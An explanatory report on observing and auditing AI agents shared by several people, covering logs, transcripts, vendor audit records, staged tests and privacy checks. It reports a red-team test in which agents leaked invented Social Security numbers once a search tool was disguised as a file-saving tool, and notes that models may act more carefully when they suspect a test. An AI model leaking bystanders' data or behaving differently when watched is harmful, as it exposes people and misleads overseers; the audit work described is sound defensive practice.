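# Observing and auditing AI agents that work alongside several people

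## What it means to audit an agent that several people share

An AI agent is a language-model system that takes actions through tools, such as a search engine, a calendar, a mailbox or a company database. It works over several steps and with some independence from the people who instruct it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) distinguishes agents from plain language models, which produce content on request, by their ability to take an open-ended goal, draw up a plan and carry it out with little human supervision. To audit an agent is to review records of what it did against a stated standard and reach findings that another person could check.

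Most of those records are logs. A log is any record that software stores while the agent runs, whether it comes from the agent's own program or another system, such as a mail server's record that a message was sent. A transcript is fuller and lists in order what the agent received, what it wrote, which tools it called and what those tools returned. Monitoring differs from auditing, though people often use the words interchangeably. Someone who monitors an agent watches it while it runs, in order to step in. An auditor usually arrives too late to stop anything, but has time to read slowly and compare runs.

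An assistant with one user is easier to audit because the person who typed the request is usually also the person whose files the assistant opened and who read the answer. In a team channel, these can be different people. Suppose seven colleagues share an agent in their chat channel. On Monday Ana asks it for a summary of customer complaints. On Tuesday Ben tells it to add the sales figures, which the agent can open because an administrator connected the finance folder months earlier. The agent posts the result in the channel, and the last entry in the log shows one message from one account. The message includes the name of a customer who had written in about a medical device, and a contractor who joined that morning reads it.

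Ana, Ben and their employer are principals, people or organisations whose instructions or interests the agent should serve. The customer is a bystander, someone who does not use the agent but whose words, image or data reach it. The audience of the message is everyone who can see it, including anyone who joins next month and scrolls back. A shared setting is any place, online or physical, where an agent deals with more than one person or affects people who do not use it.

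The long-established legal terms for acting on someone else's behalf also describe a relationship between two parties. Kolt cites the standard American definition, in which one person agrees that another will act for them and under their control, and the other consents. Kolt takes several problems from this tradition: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. These are already hard with one principal. When Ana and Ben want different things, it isn't even clear what loyalty would mean.

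People already share AI agents in several settings. In team chat, a whole channel can instruct one agent. For example, everyone in a Slack channel can see and redirect what Anthropic's Claude Tag is doing, according to Fortune (2026). *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of the subject so far, describes three more settings. Note-taking assistants capture what everyone in a meeting says, relatives control the same household devices through one assistant, and an assistant used in care may serve several people with separate histories and can attach one person's history to another.

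### How other people become involved

Chen and colleagues carried out a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied without combining the results into one estimate. They searched five research databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026, pairing terms for AI assistants with terms for people beyond a single user, such as "bystander", "shared account" and "without consent". They found 4,086 records, or 3,470 after removing duplicates. They screened these by title and abstract, then read the remaining 237 in full.

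To be included, a study had to meet three criteria. Its assistant, or a core part of that assistant, had to be of a kind that normally centers on one user. At least one other person had to be involved in the assistant's operation. And the study had to link that person's involvement to an identifiable risk. Of the 237 studies, 189 failed, including 118 on the first criterion and 65 on the third. Searching Google Scholar and following citations added 10 studies to the remaining 48, for a total of 58.

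From these they extracted 118 "risk instances", each the smallest traceable case in which an assistant built around one user came to involve someone else, with a risk attached. For 94 of them, the study supplied its own empirical support, such as interviews, an experiment or a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The other 24 rest on argument. The largest group, with 52 instances, concerns information that crosses from one person to another. Another 21 concern failures of authority and control over resources, and 20 concern confusion about who is speaking or whose turn it is. The information group contains 16 of the 24 instances that rest on argument, so nearly a third of its instances have no empirical support yet.

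The review sorts the ways in which other people become involved into five routes.

| Route | How another person comes in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared use | Several people use the same assistant, together or in turn | Members of a household give one smart-home assistant conflicting temperature preferences |
| Interaction across users | One person's assistant deals with other people, or with their assistants | A workplace assistant contacts colleagues for information its user lacks |
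| Shared infrastructure | People with separate accounts depend on the same memory, cache or database | Two people run an application in separate sessions, and its cache does not tell them apart |
| Information | One user's files and messages contain facts about someone else | An assistant with access to a mailbox reads what the owner's friends wrote |
| Sensing | A microphone or camera picks up people nearby | A wearable assistant processes the speech of passers-by |

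In the first three routes, the other person uses an assistant, deals with one, or at least has an account on the same system. In the last two, the person may have no account anywhere and may not know that an agent was present. When Chen and colleagues counted the people in their risk instances by role, 100 of 123 assignments were direct and 23 were indirect, though that split may reflect whom researchers find easy to study. The indirect routes are harder to audit because the people involved will not appear on a list of users.

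These figures describe a set of studies and, as the paper warns, do not show how often things go wrong in offices or homes. Of the 58 studies, 30 were preprints. The first test also probably leaves less evidence about agents that a company built for teams from the start, which are the ones a workplace auditor is most likely to meet.

The review notes that chat software typically gives the model all human input under a single label, "user". Unless the surrounding program adds names and keeps them, a transcript can show the messages of seven colleagues as if one person had written them. The problem gets worse as a task goes on. Chen and colleagues describe consequential actions that combined a principal's request with another participant's messages, stored memory, retrieved documents and several tool calls, so the people affected could not easily tell which contribution had produced the outcome.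 In one study they reviewed, an invalid approval led to a booking, and anyone who checked only whether the agent had completed the task would have passed it.

Prevention is also patchy. The researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risk instances and had only proposed one for another 70. The review recorded no response for the remaining 16. Where nobody has shown that a safeguard works, an organisation depends more on being able to find out afterwards what happened.

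### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of the current thinking about how to find out comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used, and proposes three complementary measures to obtain it.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows that an AI agent is involved, or which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another company's software. It can also carry an "agent card" listing details such as the agent's goal, its permissions and who deployed it. A bank could then reject requests that lack the details it requires.

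Real-time monitoring uses automated checks to flag or block behaviour as it occurs. It does not require anyone to keep a record, because a filter can delete a harmful message without storing anything. A monitor can only flag what it can recognise immediately, so Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring is best suited to clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use or a ban on sending out sensitive data.

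Activity logs record some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. The deployer and the providers of the agent's tools are both well placed to keep them. The deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to users, can in principle see everything that goes in and out. A tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own system, but may have a better view of what those requests did there.

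The paper describes more and less revealing versions of each of the three measures, without ranking the measures themselves. The more a version reveals, the more it intrudes. An identifier can show only that an agent took part, or it can identify the particular agent and its user. A log can hold occasional summaries or every step. Chan and colleagues would collect more detail for riskier activities, but they stop short of recommending immediate adoption, in large part because of privacy. If agents take over much of what people do, recording an agent's activity comes close to recording the person's.

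This scheme has a gap for shared agents because the paper defines a user as "the human individual or group" that interacts with a system and instructs it. On that reading, Ana, Ben and their five colleagues are one user, and a log could satisfy the proposal without showing which of them asked for the sales figures. An agent card could help by listing the other people the agent has dealt with, but the list wouldn't link each person to specific actions.

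Kolt raises the more general concern that monitoring may not work on agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Speed is less of a problem for an audit, because auditors can read stored records at their own pace, but the decisions are just as hard to interpret. Even with a complete transcript of the order of events and the text the model produced along the way, people may still disagree about what caused a decision.

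### Who has to make an audit possible

An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Making an agent auditable takes more than one party.

The agent's developer has to build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. It should also capture the agent's reasoning text, including how it broke the goal into parts, which plans it dropped, and how retrieved information affected its choices. The developer also has to give users a way to look up what the agent did on their behalf.

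The deployer then adapts the logging to the agent's environment, protects the logs, makes any tampering detectable, and sets up alerts so that the records are useful during an incident as well as after it. Where several agents pass work to each other, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns the tasks, is responsible for keeping the records coherent across agents and organisations.

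In Ana and Ben's channel, these could be three different companies. The chat platform could be a fourth, and it has the list of who was in the channel when the message appeared, which the others may not have.

### The questions an audit must answer

An organisation can have many logs and still be unable to work out what happened on a particular day. An auditor can better judge the records by checking whether someone who was not there could use them to answer five questions about any action.

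1. What did the agent do? This means the tool calls and their results as well as the message that people saw. The agent's own summary of its work is a claim to check against the other records.

2. At whose request? Ana asked for the summary and Ben for the figures, and the posted document came from both. Sometimes nobody asked: Claude Tag, as Quartz (2026) reported, has an ambient mode in which it acts on its own initiative. The record then has to show what set the agent off, and who had switched that mode on.

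3. With what permission? The agent was able to open the finance folder because of an administrator's decision months before. Whether Ben himself had the right to see those figures, or to show them to the channel, is a separate matter, and a log of successful file access does not settle it.

4. Who saw it? The answer has to cover the contractor, and also people who joined later and read the history. A membership list exported on the day of the audit will give the wrong audience for a message from last spring.

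5. With what effect? A log entry can establish that the message went out. Whether a colleague changed a forecast because of it, or the contractor passed the customer's name on, is something the auditor will mostly have to learn from other systems and from the people themselves.

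## Where to observe, and what each method misses

Each record of an agent's work covers only one place. In Ana and Ben's case, the finance service logged that the agent's account had opened a folder, but it didn't log Ben's request, which he typed in the chat channel, where the service has no access. Answering all five questions requires looking in several places, which differ in who controls them and how much they expose about people.

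| Where to look | What it shows | What it misses | Who controls it | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible thread | Requests and replies as the channel saw them | Most tool calls, private messages, text that someone later changed | Chat platform and its administrators | Low, since members could read it already |
| Agent's transcript | Inputs, replies, tool calls and results, in order | What other systems did with a request, who read the output | The agent's vendor or deployer | High, because it holds full text, including bystanders' words |
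| Memory files | What the agent kept for later tasks | What it read and did not keep, earlier versions of a note | Administrators, sometimes channel members | Medium to high, since people may not know of notes about them |
| Logs of connected services | Which account did what to which file, and when | Who asked, and why | Each service's administrator | Low, since most services keep them anyway |
| Network records | Which outside addresses the agent contacted | Usually the content, and any traffic that took another path | Vendor or the company's network team | Low to medium |
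| Screen or audio recording | What people said and saw around the agent | Tool calls in the background | Whoever starts the recording | Very high, for everyone in range |
| Human observer | Reactions, side conversations, habits | Background activity, and behaviour when nobody is watching | The audit team, with the group's agreement | High, though the observer can leave things out |
| Participants' reports | What people meant, understood and did next | What they forgot, never noticed or would rather not tell | Each participant | Low for the speaker, higher for people they talk about |

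The thread is the easiest place to start. It has the exact wording of the request and the reply, which is enough to settle many disputes. But people edit and delete messages, and the thread doesn't show most of what an agent does between the request and the reply. It would also look complete even if Ben had added an instruction in a direct message.

A transcript covers that middle part. It can put Ben's message, the call that opened the finance folder and the post in the channel into one sequence, so it is the most useful single record for an audit. But it records events only from the agent's side. If a mail tool returned "sent", the transcript shows that result, but only the mail server's log can show whether the message arrived. The transcript also contains whatever the agent read, such as the customer's remarks about the medical device.

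Memory files show what the agent carried from one task to the next. A note written in May saying that Ben signs off the sales figures might explain why the agent obeyed him in June. But people can correct or delete notes, so the file an auditor opens in September may not be the one the agent read in June. Without dated copies, the file shows little beyond what was in the agent's memory on the day of the audit.

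Connected services keep logs for their own purposes, and the company usually controls these logs, so the agent's vendor can't easily alter them. In a shared setting, the account in the log is often the agent's own service account, so the log doesn't show which person made the request. Network records can reveal that the agent contacted a service nobody knew it used, but they only cover traffic that passes the recording point, and encryption usually hides the content.

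Some of what matters in a group never reaches a computer log. Ben might read the figures aloud on a call, or a visitor might see them on a meeting-room screen. A recording can capture this and lets an auditor compare what people said with what a note-taking agent wrote down. Microsoft announced in a notice to administrators, *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* (2024), that the audit record for a meeting with its assistant Copilot would link to the video recording. The link is convenient for an auditor, but the recording captures everyone present for as long as it runs.

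A human observer can be more selective, for example by choosing not to write down a private remark. Someone who sits in on a team's meetings for a week may also notice that people paste the agent's answers into reports without reading them. But the observer sees only those meetings, and people probably behave differently with a stranger in the room.

Participants know things that nobody else does, such as what Ben meant by "the sales figures" and whether he knew that a contractor had joined. It is better to ask them soon, and before they see the log, because the log will shape what they remember. Bystanders who never noticed the agent can't report on it.

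### Claude Tag's audit pages

Anthropic documents the records for Claude Tag in some detail, including their gaps. Its audit page, in the version of 3 December 2026, lists five places to look: an Activity page in the administrator settings, the memory files, the attribution on each action in a connected tool, those tools' own audit logs, and session transcripts. Only people with the Owner role in the customer's Claude organisation can open the Activity page, which has tabs for scheduled work, memory and network events.

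The tab for scheduled work covers routines, which are standing tasks the agent runs at set times or in response to events. Each routine's details name the member who created it. One-off requests aren't recorded there, and Anthropic writes that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked", so an Owner who wants to find Ben's request has to look elsewhere.

The network tab offers an export of the requests that the agent sent to other services. In July 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's page *Review what Claude Tag has done* described the export as an hourly file that left out traffic for Git (a system for tracking changes to code) and the Model Context Protocol, or MCP (a common standard for connecting models to tools). The tab appeared only for organisations that had the export enabled, and other customers had to ask their account team for it.

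The December version calls the export "best effort". A request can go through without an entry, so the export can help show that the agent contacted a service but can't show that it didn't. Anthropic advises customers to also check the connected service's own log and, where they have it, the transcript.

Two other Anthropic pages describe more complete records. *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, an undated blog post, says that "every routine, memory write, and network call made with agent credentials is recorded". *What is Claude Tag?*, a help article in its version of 23 June 2026, describes an audit view that lists every scheduled and one-time task and all network calls made under the agent's identity. This is hard to reconcile with the documentation of 14 July, which already said there was no list of every task and requester. Claude Tag was in beta throughout, so the product may have changed,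 or one of the pages may have been wrong.

The blog post and the December page can both be true if Anthropic records every call on its own servers but some entries never reach the export. The difference would matter to an investigator inside Anthropic, but a customer who relies on the export can't recover the missing entries. An auditor should work from the documentation, note its version date, and treat the sentence in the blog post as a claim about Anthropic's systems that customers can't check directly.

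Transcripts fill much of the gap, but customers need the Enterprise plan and the Compliance API, which lets their software retrieve records from Anthropic. Claude Tag is also available on the cheaper Team plan, according to the June help article. Without transcripts, a Team customer would have to match Ben's Slack message to an entry in the finance log by time and subject. This works when there are few requests, but the match becomes less certain when several people are asking for similar things.

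Even these transcripts are incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the interface cuts each tool input, and each text entry in a tool's result, at 10,000 bytes by default. That is a few pages of English, so a long spreadsheet would lose most of its rows. The reviewer can raise the limit to about one megabyte. Files appear as text only. According to Anthropic's reference page for cloud sessions, which include Claude Tag's, the transcripts also omit images and "thinking" blocks, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. A reviewer who wants to know why the agent included the customer's name can see the steps before and after that decision, but not any reasoning the model may have written about it.

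It is also useful to compare the thread with the transcript. According to Anthropic's page about stored data, a transcript keeps messages, including those from guests, even after someone edits or deletes them in Slack. If the two differ, somebody probably changed the thread. One conversation may also spread over several transcripts, because the agent replaces its channel-level sessions after about an hour of quiet or about a day of age, and archives the old ones.

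Like a missing network entry, a missing transcript does not prove that nothing happened. Owners can have inactive sessions deleted automatically after 30 days or more, and the organisation's audit log does not record these deletions or those that start in Slack, such as when someone deletes a channel. Anthropic captures transcripts of sessions on members' own machines only while the Compliance API is on, so switching it on after an incident may be too late for some related records.

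### Microsoft's records for Copilot

Microsoft's standard audit records have nearly the opposite strengths. When a person uses Copilot, Purview, the company's compliance software, records who used it, when and in which application. As Microsoft described it in February 2026, the record also lists the files, messages and sites that Copilot accessed to answer, and any confidentiality labels on them. It also shows whether a policy blocked the access and whether Copilot detected a file with hidden instructions meant to hijack it. An auditor can therefore search for everything Ben asked Copilot to do, which the Activity page for Claude Tag does not allow.

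The audit log does not include the text of the conversation, however. The field list in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* has an identifier for each prompt and response but no field for the text. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide for administrators, also says that an entry shows only that a conversation took place and which files it involved. To read the conversation, the auditor has to open another part of Purview, where Microsoft makes prompts and responses available if the company has set up the right permissions and policies. For agents that customers build themselves in Copilot Studio, Microsoft writes only that the tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text", which sounds much like Anthropic's "best effort".

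In one of Microsoft's sample records, a person is using Copilot in Word with a document called AboutElephants open. The list of accessed resources is empty. The document appears only under "Contexts", the field that describes where the person was working, so a search limited to accessed resources would miss it.

The context field in this format can hold the identifier of a Teams channel or meeting, but no field records the other people who were there, so the auditor has to get the attendance list from Teams. Microsoft has a separate record type for Facilitator, an agent that keeps shared notes and helps moderate meetings. Its entries distinguish updates to the notes from messages, so an auditor can at least see that the agent changed notes everyone in the meeting relied on.

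Coverage also depends on which company made the agent. Microsoft includes records for its own products in its ordinary audit service. It records other companies' AI applications only if the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing, and it keeps those records for 180 days. A company that uses both kinds of agent but hasn't turned on this billing may have a full year of records for its Microsoft agent and none for the other.

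### AudAgent and observation from the user's side

Vendors and employers control most of the records described so far. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) instead runs alongside the agent on the user's own computer. It reads the traffic between the agent, the language model and the tools, and compares it with a privacy policy during the task.

It first has to turn the policy, which lawyers wrote as prose, into something a program can check. Each entry in the result has five parts: a type of data, how the company collects it, for what purpose, which third parties may receive it, and how long the company keeps it. Four language models read the policy separately, and AudAgent keeps an entry if at least three of them found it. Suppose each model judges an entry correctly with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, and that before the vote the entry is as likely to be right as wrong.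 If $m$ of $M$ models vote for it, the probability that it belongs is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2m-M}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and three votes out of four, this comes to about 0.94. The figure is optimistic because it assumes that the models err independently, which the paper concedes is an idealisation. Models trained on similar text may misread the same vague clause in the same way.

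While the agent runs, a detector called Presidio picks out names, email addresses and other personal data. AudAgent labels each item with where it came from, whether the task used it, which tool received it and how long ago it was collected. It uses a hierarchy of terms to classify an email address as "contact information". It tracks each type of data through collection, use and disclosure, and an item can move to the next stage only if the policy allows it. Suppose a policy permits a company to collect an email address directly, share it with Google's office software and keep it for 30 days. If the agent sends the address to Google on the second day, AudAgent allows the transfer. If the agent sends it to a different tool, AudAgent flags the transfer and can block it.

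In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to search for a friend, Bob, and save a fuller contact profile. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the agent to collect and process Bob's data, but the user had added a rule against disclosing certain personal email addresses to outside tools. AudAgent flagged the agent when it put Bob's email address into a web search. Bob was a bystander, and his protection depended on the user having added that rule.

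On 100 prompts from one test set, AudAgent found 75% of the personal data, and 86% of what it flagged was correct. On 100 samples from a harder set, those figures fell to 52% and 64%. The paper proves that data passing the checks complies with the policy, but the proof assumes that the detector finds all the sensitive data the policy covers. Since the detector missed between a quarter and nearly half of the personal data in these tests, a clean result is weak evidence of compliance, though flags are still worth reading.

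AudAgent's test of purpose is also loose, because it counts data as relevant if the data appears later in the task, including in a tool call. If an agent sent an address for no good reason, the address would count as relevant just because the agent sent it. Only the rule on recipients could catch this mistake, and it may miss it because privacy policies often permit sharing with "service providers" in general.

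Speed is less of an obstacle. For the three agents the researchers could time, AudAgent added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to tasks of two to four seconds. This range comes from the measured times; the paper's text gives 0.29 as the lower figure. Startup took another 3.7 seconds on average.

For a shared agent, these numbers matter less than AudAgent's requirement that the software directing the agent run on the user's own device. Claude Tag's sessions run in Anthropic's cloud or on machines the customer's organisation manages, so neither Ana nor Ben could attach AudAgent to one from a laptop. The organisation might be able to build something similar on its own machines, but the employer would again be the one doing the monitoring.

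### When a staged test is enough

Zheng and colleagues also ran a test that nobody should run with real people's data. They gave four agents made-up US Social Security numbers and asked them to search the web for leaks. All four refused. The researchers then disguised the search tool as a tool for saving a file. The agents running on Claude and Gemini handed over the number, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. These models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones, but auditors can still use the method. In a staged test like this, the auditor invents the people and data, sets up a situation and watches what the agent does.

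Such a test can replace recording real use when an auditor wants to know what the system permits. Anthropic's blog post explains that in Claude Tag, a channel member who cannot open a code repository can still have the agent read it if an administrator has granted the channel that access. An auditor can check whether the same is true of the finance folder by adding a test account to the channel and asking the agent to read the folder, without going through a month of the team's messages. If software outside the model enforces the limit, the result doesn't depend on whether the model suspects a test.

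Staged actions also work well for testing the records themselves. The auditor has the agent make a known request at a known time and checks which logs contain it. Anthropic's documentation recommends this kind of check for a new connection. Repeating it gives a rough measure of how complete a best-effort export is. If 200 planted requests all appear, the export probably misses fewer than about 1.5% of requests under the same conditions (the usual 95% bound for zero misses in $n$ independent trials is roughly $3/n$). It might miss more on a busy day.

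A staged test is weaker where the model has a choice, such as whether to leave the customer's name out of a summary. Language models' reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a situation looks like a test, and the clues are often obvious, such as an empty channel, an invented company or a friend called Bob. A model that is more careful when it detects signs of a test will look better in the test than it is in daily use, so a pass is harder to interpret than a failure. The agents that gave away the invented number did so despite any signs of a test they may have detected, whereas GPT-4o's refusal might not carry over to ordinary work. Failures also need some caution, because a model may be less careful about exposing people it treats as fictional.

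An auditor can reduce the problem by building the test from a real channel's history, with names and details changed, and by varying the clues and checking whether the behaviour changes. Keeping the model's reasoning during the test also helps, because Claude Tag's exported transcripts would not include it. A small sample of real use is still necessary. If the agent withholds names in 95% of staged summaries but 70% of real ones, the audit's finding is the 70% rate.

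No staged test can establish what Ana and Ben's team asked for last month, or whether the contractor read the answer.

### Choosing two sources for each question

An audit should use at least two sources for each question, controlled by different parties and not open to being corrupted together by a single fault. At least one should come from outside the agent's own software. An agent's summary and its transcript count as one source, as do two screens that display the same log. If several pairs of sources would answer the question, the auditor should choose the least intrusive pair.

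| Question | A first source | A second, independent source |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Transcript | Log of the service where the action took place |
| At whose request? | Chat platform's copy of the thread, or the creator's name on a routine | The requester's own account, taken before they see the record |
| With what permission? | Administrator's settings and their change history | The service's access log for that date; a staged request if only today's permission matters |
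| Who saw it? | The channel's history of who joined and left | Reports from members, or an observer's notes for a live meeting |
| With what effect? | Later changes in other systems, such as an edited forecast | Interviews with the people who made those changes |

An auditor who reports that something did not happen has to show that at least one source would have recorded the event at the time, for instance because that source caught planted actions in the same week. If no source meets that test, the auditor should report only that they found no sign of the event in the places named.

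The transcript and a service's log sometimes disagree. If the transcript contains a request to the finance service and the service's log does not, the request may have failed before it reached the service, the agent may have used a different account, or the two systems may record times in different time zones. The auditor should rule these out before suggesting that anyone removed an entry, and should report the discrepancy if it remains unexplained.

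## What a group setting adds to the record

Two independent sources can agree on every step an agent took and still omit facts an auditor needs to judge those steps, such as who was speaking, to whom, and who else could read the reply. Developers of single-user software have little reason to store these facts. In a group, they can change with every message, and an auditor will find them months later only if someone arranged to keep them.

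Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that software for shared agents store identity, authority, provenance (where information came from) and visibility as separate fields, rather than mixing them into the prompt text. An audit needs a few more fields to record when people edit messages or approve things with an emoji.

| Field | What to store | Question that fails without it |
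|---|---|---|
| Stable speaker identity | The account's permanent identifier, and the display name at the time | Did Ana give this instruction, or someone using her name? |
| Person addressed | Whether the speaker was talking to the agent, a colleague or everyone | Did anyone ask the agent to do this? |
| Audience at that moment | Everyone who could read the message when it appeared, including guests | Could someone read it who had no right to? |
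| Joins and departures | The time of each, who invited the person, and how much history they could read | Who could read it afterwards? |
| Authority | Who had the right to decide this matter on that date | Which of two conflicting instructions should the agent have followed? |
| Edits and deletions | Every version, with its time and editor | What did the instruction say when the agent acted on it? |
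| Reactions used as approval | Who reacted, to which version, and whether they later took it back | Who approved the action, and what text did they approve? |
| Private side conversations | That one took place, when and with whom, and which task it fed into | Did an instruction from outside the channel change the result? |
| Source of a shared memory | Who supplied the information, who or what wrote the note, and later changes | Whose word was the agent relying on? |

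Display names are poor identifiers because people can change them and two people can have the same one. The permanent identifier solves this, but the display name is still worth keeping because it is what colleagues saw, and the agent may have had no other way to identify the person.

The person addressed is harder to record because people often don't name them. If Ben writes "can you send it to the client?", he may be asking Ana rather than the agent. Chen and colleagues describe studies in which assistants misidentified the speaker or the person addressed, answered remarks that people had made to each other, or repeated an answer that another participant had already given. It helps if the log shows what triggered the agent, such as a mention of its name, a reply to one of its messages, or its own guess that someone wanted it to respond.

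Job titles are a poor guide to who has authority. In one test, Yang and colleagues gave the most junior person the highest authority and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task, not title. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%. A human auditor could make the same mistake by deciding that a manager's instruction should have taken priority even though an analyst owned the task.

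Emoji reactions can mislead an auditor about what someone approved. Suppose the agent asks "Shall I send this version?" and Ana adds a thumbs-up. If someone then edits the message and the thumbs-up stays, the thread seems to show that she approved a text she never read. Even if nobody edits the message, she may have meant only that she had seen it. Unless the team has agreed which symbol counts as approval, the auditor has to ask her what she meant.

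The auditor often needs to know only that a side conversation happened. If Ben privately sent the agent an instruction and the result appeared in the channel, a link between the two is enough to show that the thread is incomplete. The link doesn't have to give everyone in the channel, or every auditor, access to what Ben wrote.

Shared memory can separate a statement from the person who made it. A note that "Ben signs off the sales figures" might have come from Ben's manager, from Ben himself or from a joke that the agent took literally. The agent usually writes such notes itself, so a log that records only the author of each note will usually list the agent. Deleting or redacting information in shared memory also did not always remove it consistently for every user, according to work cited by Chen and colleagues.

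### When the record begins as speech

Meeting software has to work out who spoke before it can store a name. If each person joins from their own device, it can use the account that sent the audio. If four people share a microphone, it divides the recording into stretches that each seem to come from one voice, gives each voice a label such as "Speaker 2", and matches the label to a person, sometimes by comparing the voice with a stored sample. A mistake at the last step can put the wrong name on everything one person said.

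Chen and colleagues report that voice assistants have mistaken people nearby, or people who sounded like the main user, for that user. What the other person said could then change a request in progress or bring up the user's information. In a transcript, the user would seem to have asked for the change.

Short remarks are particularly risky because a spoken "yes" lasts less than a second and gives the software little to compare, yet it may approve a payment. The log should therefore keep the software's label separate from the name, and record the time in the recording, any confidence score, and who corrected the name. An auditor shouldn't base a finding about a person on a name that software assigned unless other evidence supports it. An attendance list can't show which of the people in the room said "yes", though it can rule out someone who wasn't there.

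### The audience test

Who can read a reply matters most when the agent has wide access. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from a white paper by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A finance chief's agent works in a Slack channel with the finance chief's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the pay budget, and the agent posts an answer that tells the whole channel what the chief executive earns. Every access check in the log would have succeeded, because the system checked whether the finance chief may open the files.

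Kolhe proposes working out what each person in the audience may see before the agent fetches anything, and limiting the agent to what all of them may see. Kolhe's employer, Okta, sells software for managing access, so it may benefit from this rule. The rule makes sense even without the four security flaws in the article, which are weak support for it because they all involved attackers rather than colleagues who could read too much in a channel.

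An auditor can apply it to messages that the agent has already posted. Let $A_t(m)$ be everyone who has been able to read message $m$ at some point up to time $t$, and let $C(i)$ be everyone whom the organisation's rules allow to see item $i$. Disclosing the item in that message is proper only if

$$A_t(m) \subseteq C(i)$$

Everyone in the audience must be cleared for every item in a message. The audience starts with the people who can read the message when it appears, and it grows whenever someone joins who can read the history. It never shrinks, because a person who leaves has already had the chance to read the message. Kolhe's article does not discuss people who join later.

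Suppose Carla, Dev, Elif, Femi, Greta and Hugo are planning an office move in a channel with an agent. On 3 March, Carla asks for an update. The agent posts the moving date, the price the company has agreed with a furniture supplier, and the news that Hugo can't help in April because he is having an operation. The date is public, and any employee is allowed to know the price. Hugo had told only his manager, Greta, about the operation. On 10 March, Dev invites a guest, Iris, who works for a rival supplier and can read the channel's history.

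| Item | Who may see it | 3 March, six members | 10 March, after Iris joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving date | Anyone | Pass | Pass |
| Supplier's price | All employees | Pass | Fail: Iris |
| Hugo's operation | Hugo and Greta | Fail: Carla, Dev, Elif and Femi | Fail: the same four and Iris |

Dev's invitation and the setting that lets guests read old messages exposed the price. The agent did nothing between the two dates, so the auditor should not blame the price failure on what it posted on 3 March. If Iris asks about furniture on 12 March and the agent repeats the price, that is a new disclosure, made with her already in the audience. The failure over Hugo's operation happened on 3 March, regardless of who joined later.

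The price would have passed on 10 March if the channel had hidden older messages from guests, or if Carla had deleted the update on 8 March and no readable copy remained. Neither change would have helped Hugo. To reach these results, the auditor needs the time Iris joined, the history setting on that date, the time of any deletion and the permissions at the time. A failure shows only that Iris could have read the price.

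The test is strict, and in a large channel there may be very little that everyone is allowed to see. The presence of one guest could prevent the agent from answering most questions. A team can avoid much of this problem by giving guests their own channel, where the agent has access to less.

### Contextual integrity

A list of permissions can show that the agent shouldn't have told the channel about Hugo's operation, but it doesn't explain why it was fine for Greta to know. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, offers an explanation. People share information under the norms of a particular setting, such as a clinic or a workplace, and passing it on is proper only if the new flow fits those norms. Describing a flow takes five facts: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared.

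Hugo told Greta about his health so that she could arrange cover. When the agent posted this in the channel, the subject and type of information were the same, but the sender, the recipients and the terms on which it was shared had changed.

Most of the fields in the first table help an auditor reconstruct such a flow. Speaker identity and the source of a memory help establish the sender, and the audience, joins and departures show who the recipients were. The terms are often in a side conversation, where Hugo might have written "just between us". The auditor usually has to read the message itself to find the subject and type of information, and the subject may be a bystander who isn't on any member list.

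The terms on which someone shared information also matter when a message passes the audience test. If the agent later mentioned the operation in a draft of Hugo's performance review and sent the draft only to Greta, it would pass, because she is cleared to know about the operation. But Hugo didn't tell her about it to help her judge his work.

*Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between agents, found that leading models largely failed to respect contextual integrity when they used what they remembered about a user. They leaked more as conversations went on, and leaks tended to accompany more complete work on the task. Runs that leaked would therefore tend to score well in an audit that measured only task completion.

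### A model of an agent with several principals

Yang and colleagues express the problem as a decision with several people's interests in it. Each of $N$ users has a level of authority $p_i$, a private context $C_i$, such as their files and preferences, and a utility function $U_i$, which scores how well an action serves them. The agent chooses an action $a$, which could be a reply, a tool call or a decision about what to disclose:

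$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \bigl[\, w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a) \,\bigr]$$

Here $a^{*}$ is the action the agent should take, and $w_i$ is the weight that user $i$'s interests receive, which someone outside the model has to set. Each score $U_i(a)$ also depends on that user's private context $C_i$ and authority $p_i$. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions that the written policy permits, given the information the group shares. The policy forbids the agent to follow a request that conflicts with one from someone with more authority, or to reveal private information to someone not authorised to receive it, however useful either might be.

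Suppose that posting the sales figures would help everyone in Ana and Ben's channel except the contractor, who isn't allowed to see them. The sum might be very high, but the action is outside $\mathcal{F}$, so the agent shouldn't take it. The formal model lets an auditor distinguish a broken rule from a poor choice among permitted actions, but the auditor needs the policy and weights that applied that day, and few teams are likely to have written weights down. The researchers fixed theirs in advance, so their tests measure how well a model follows an explicit policy, not how well it balances people's interests without one.

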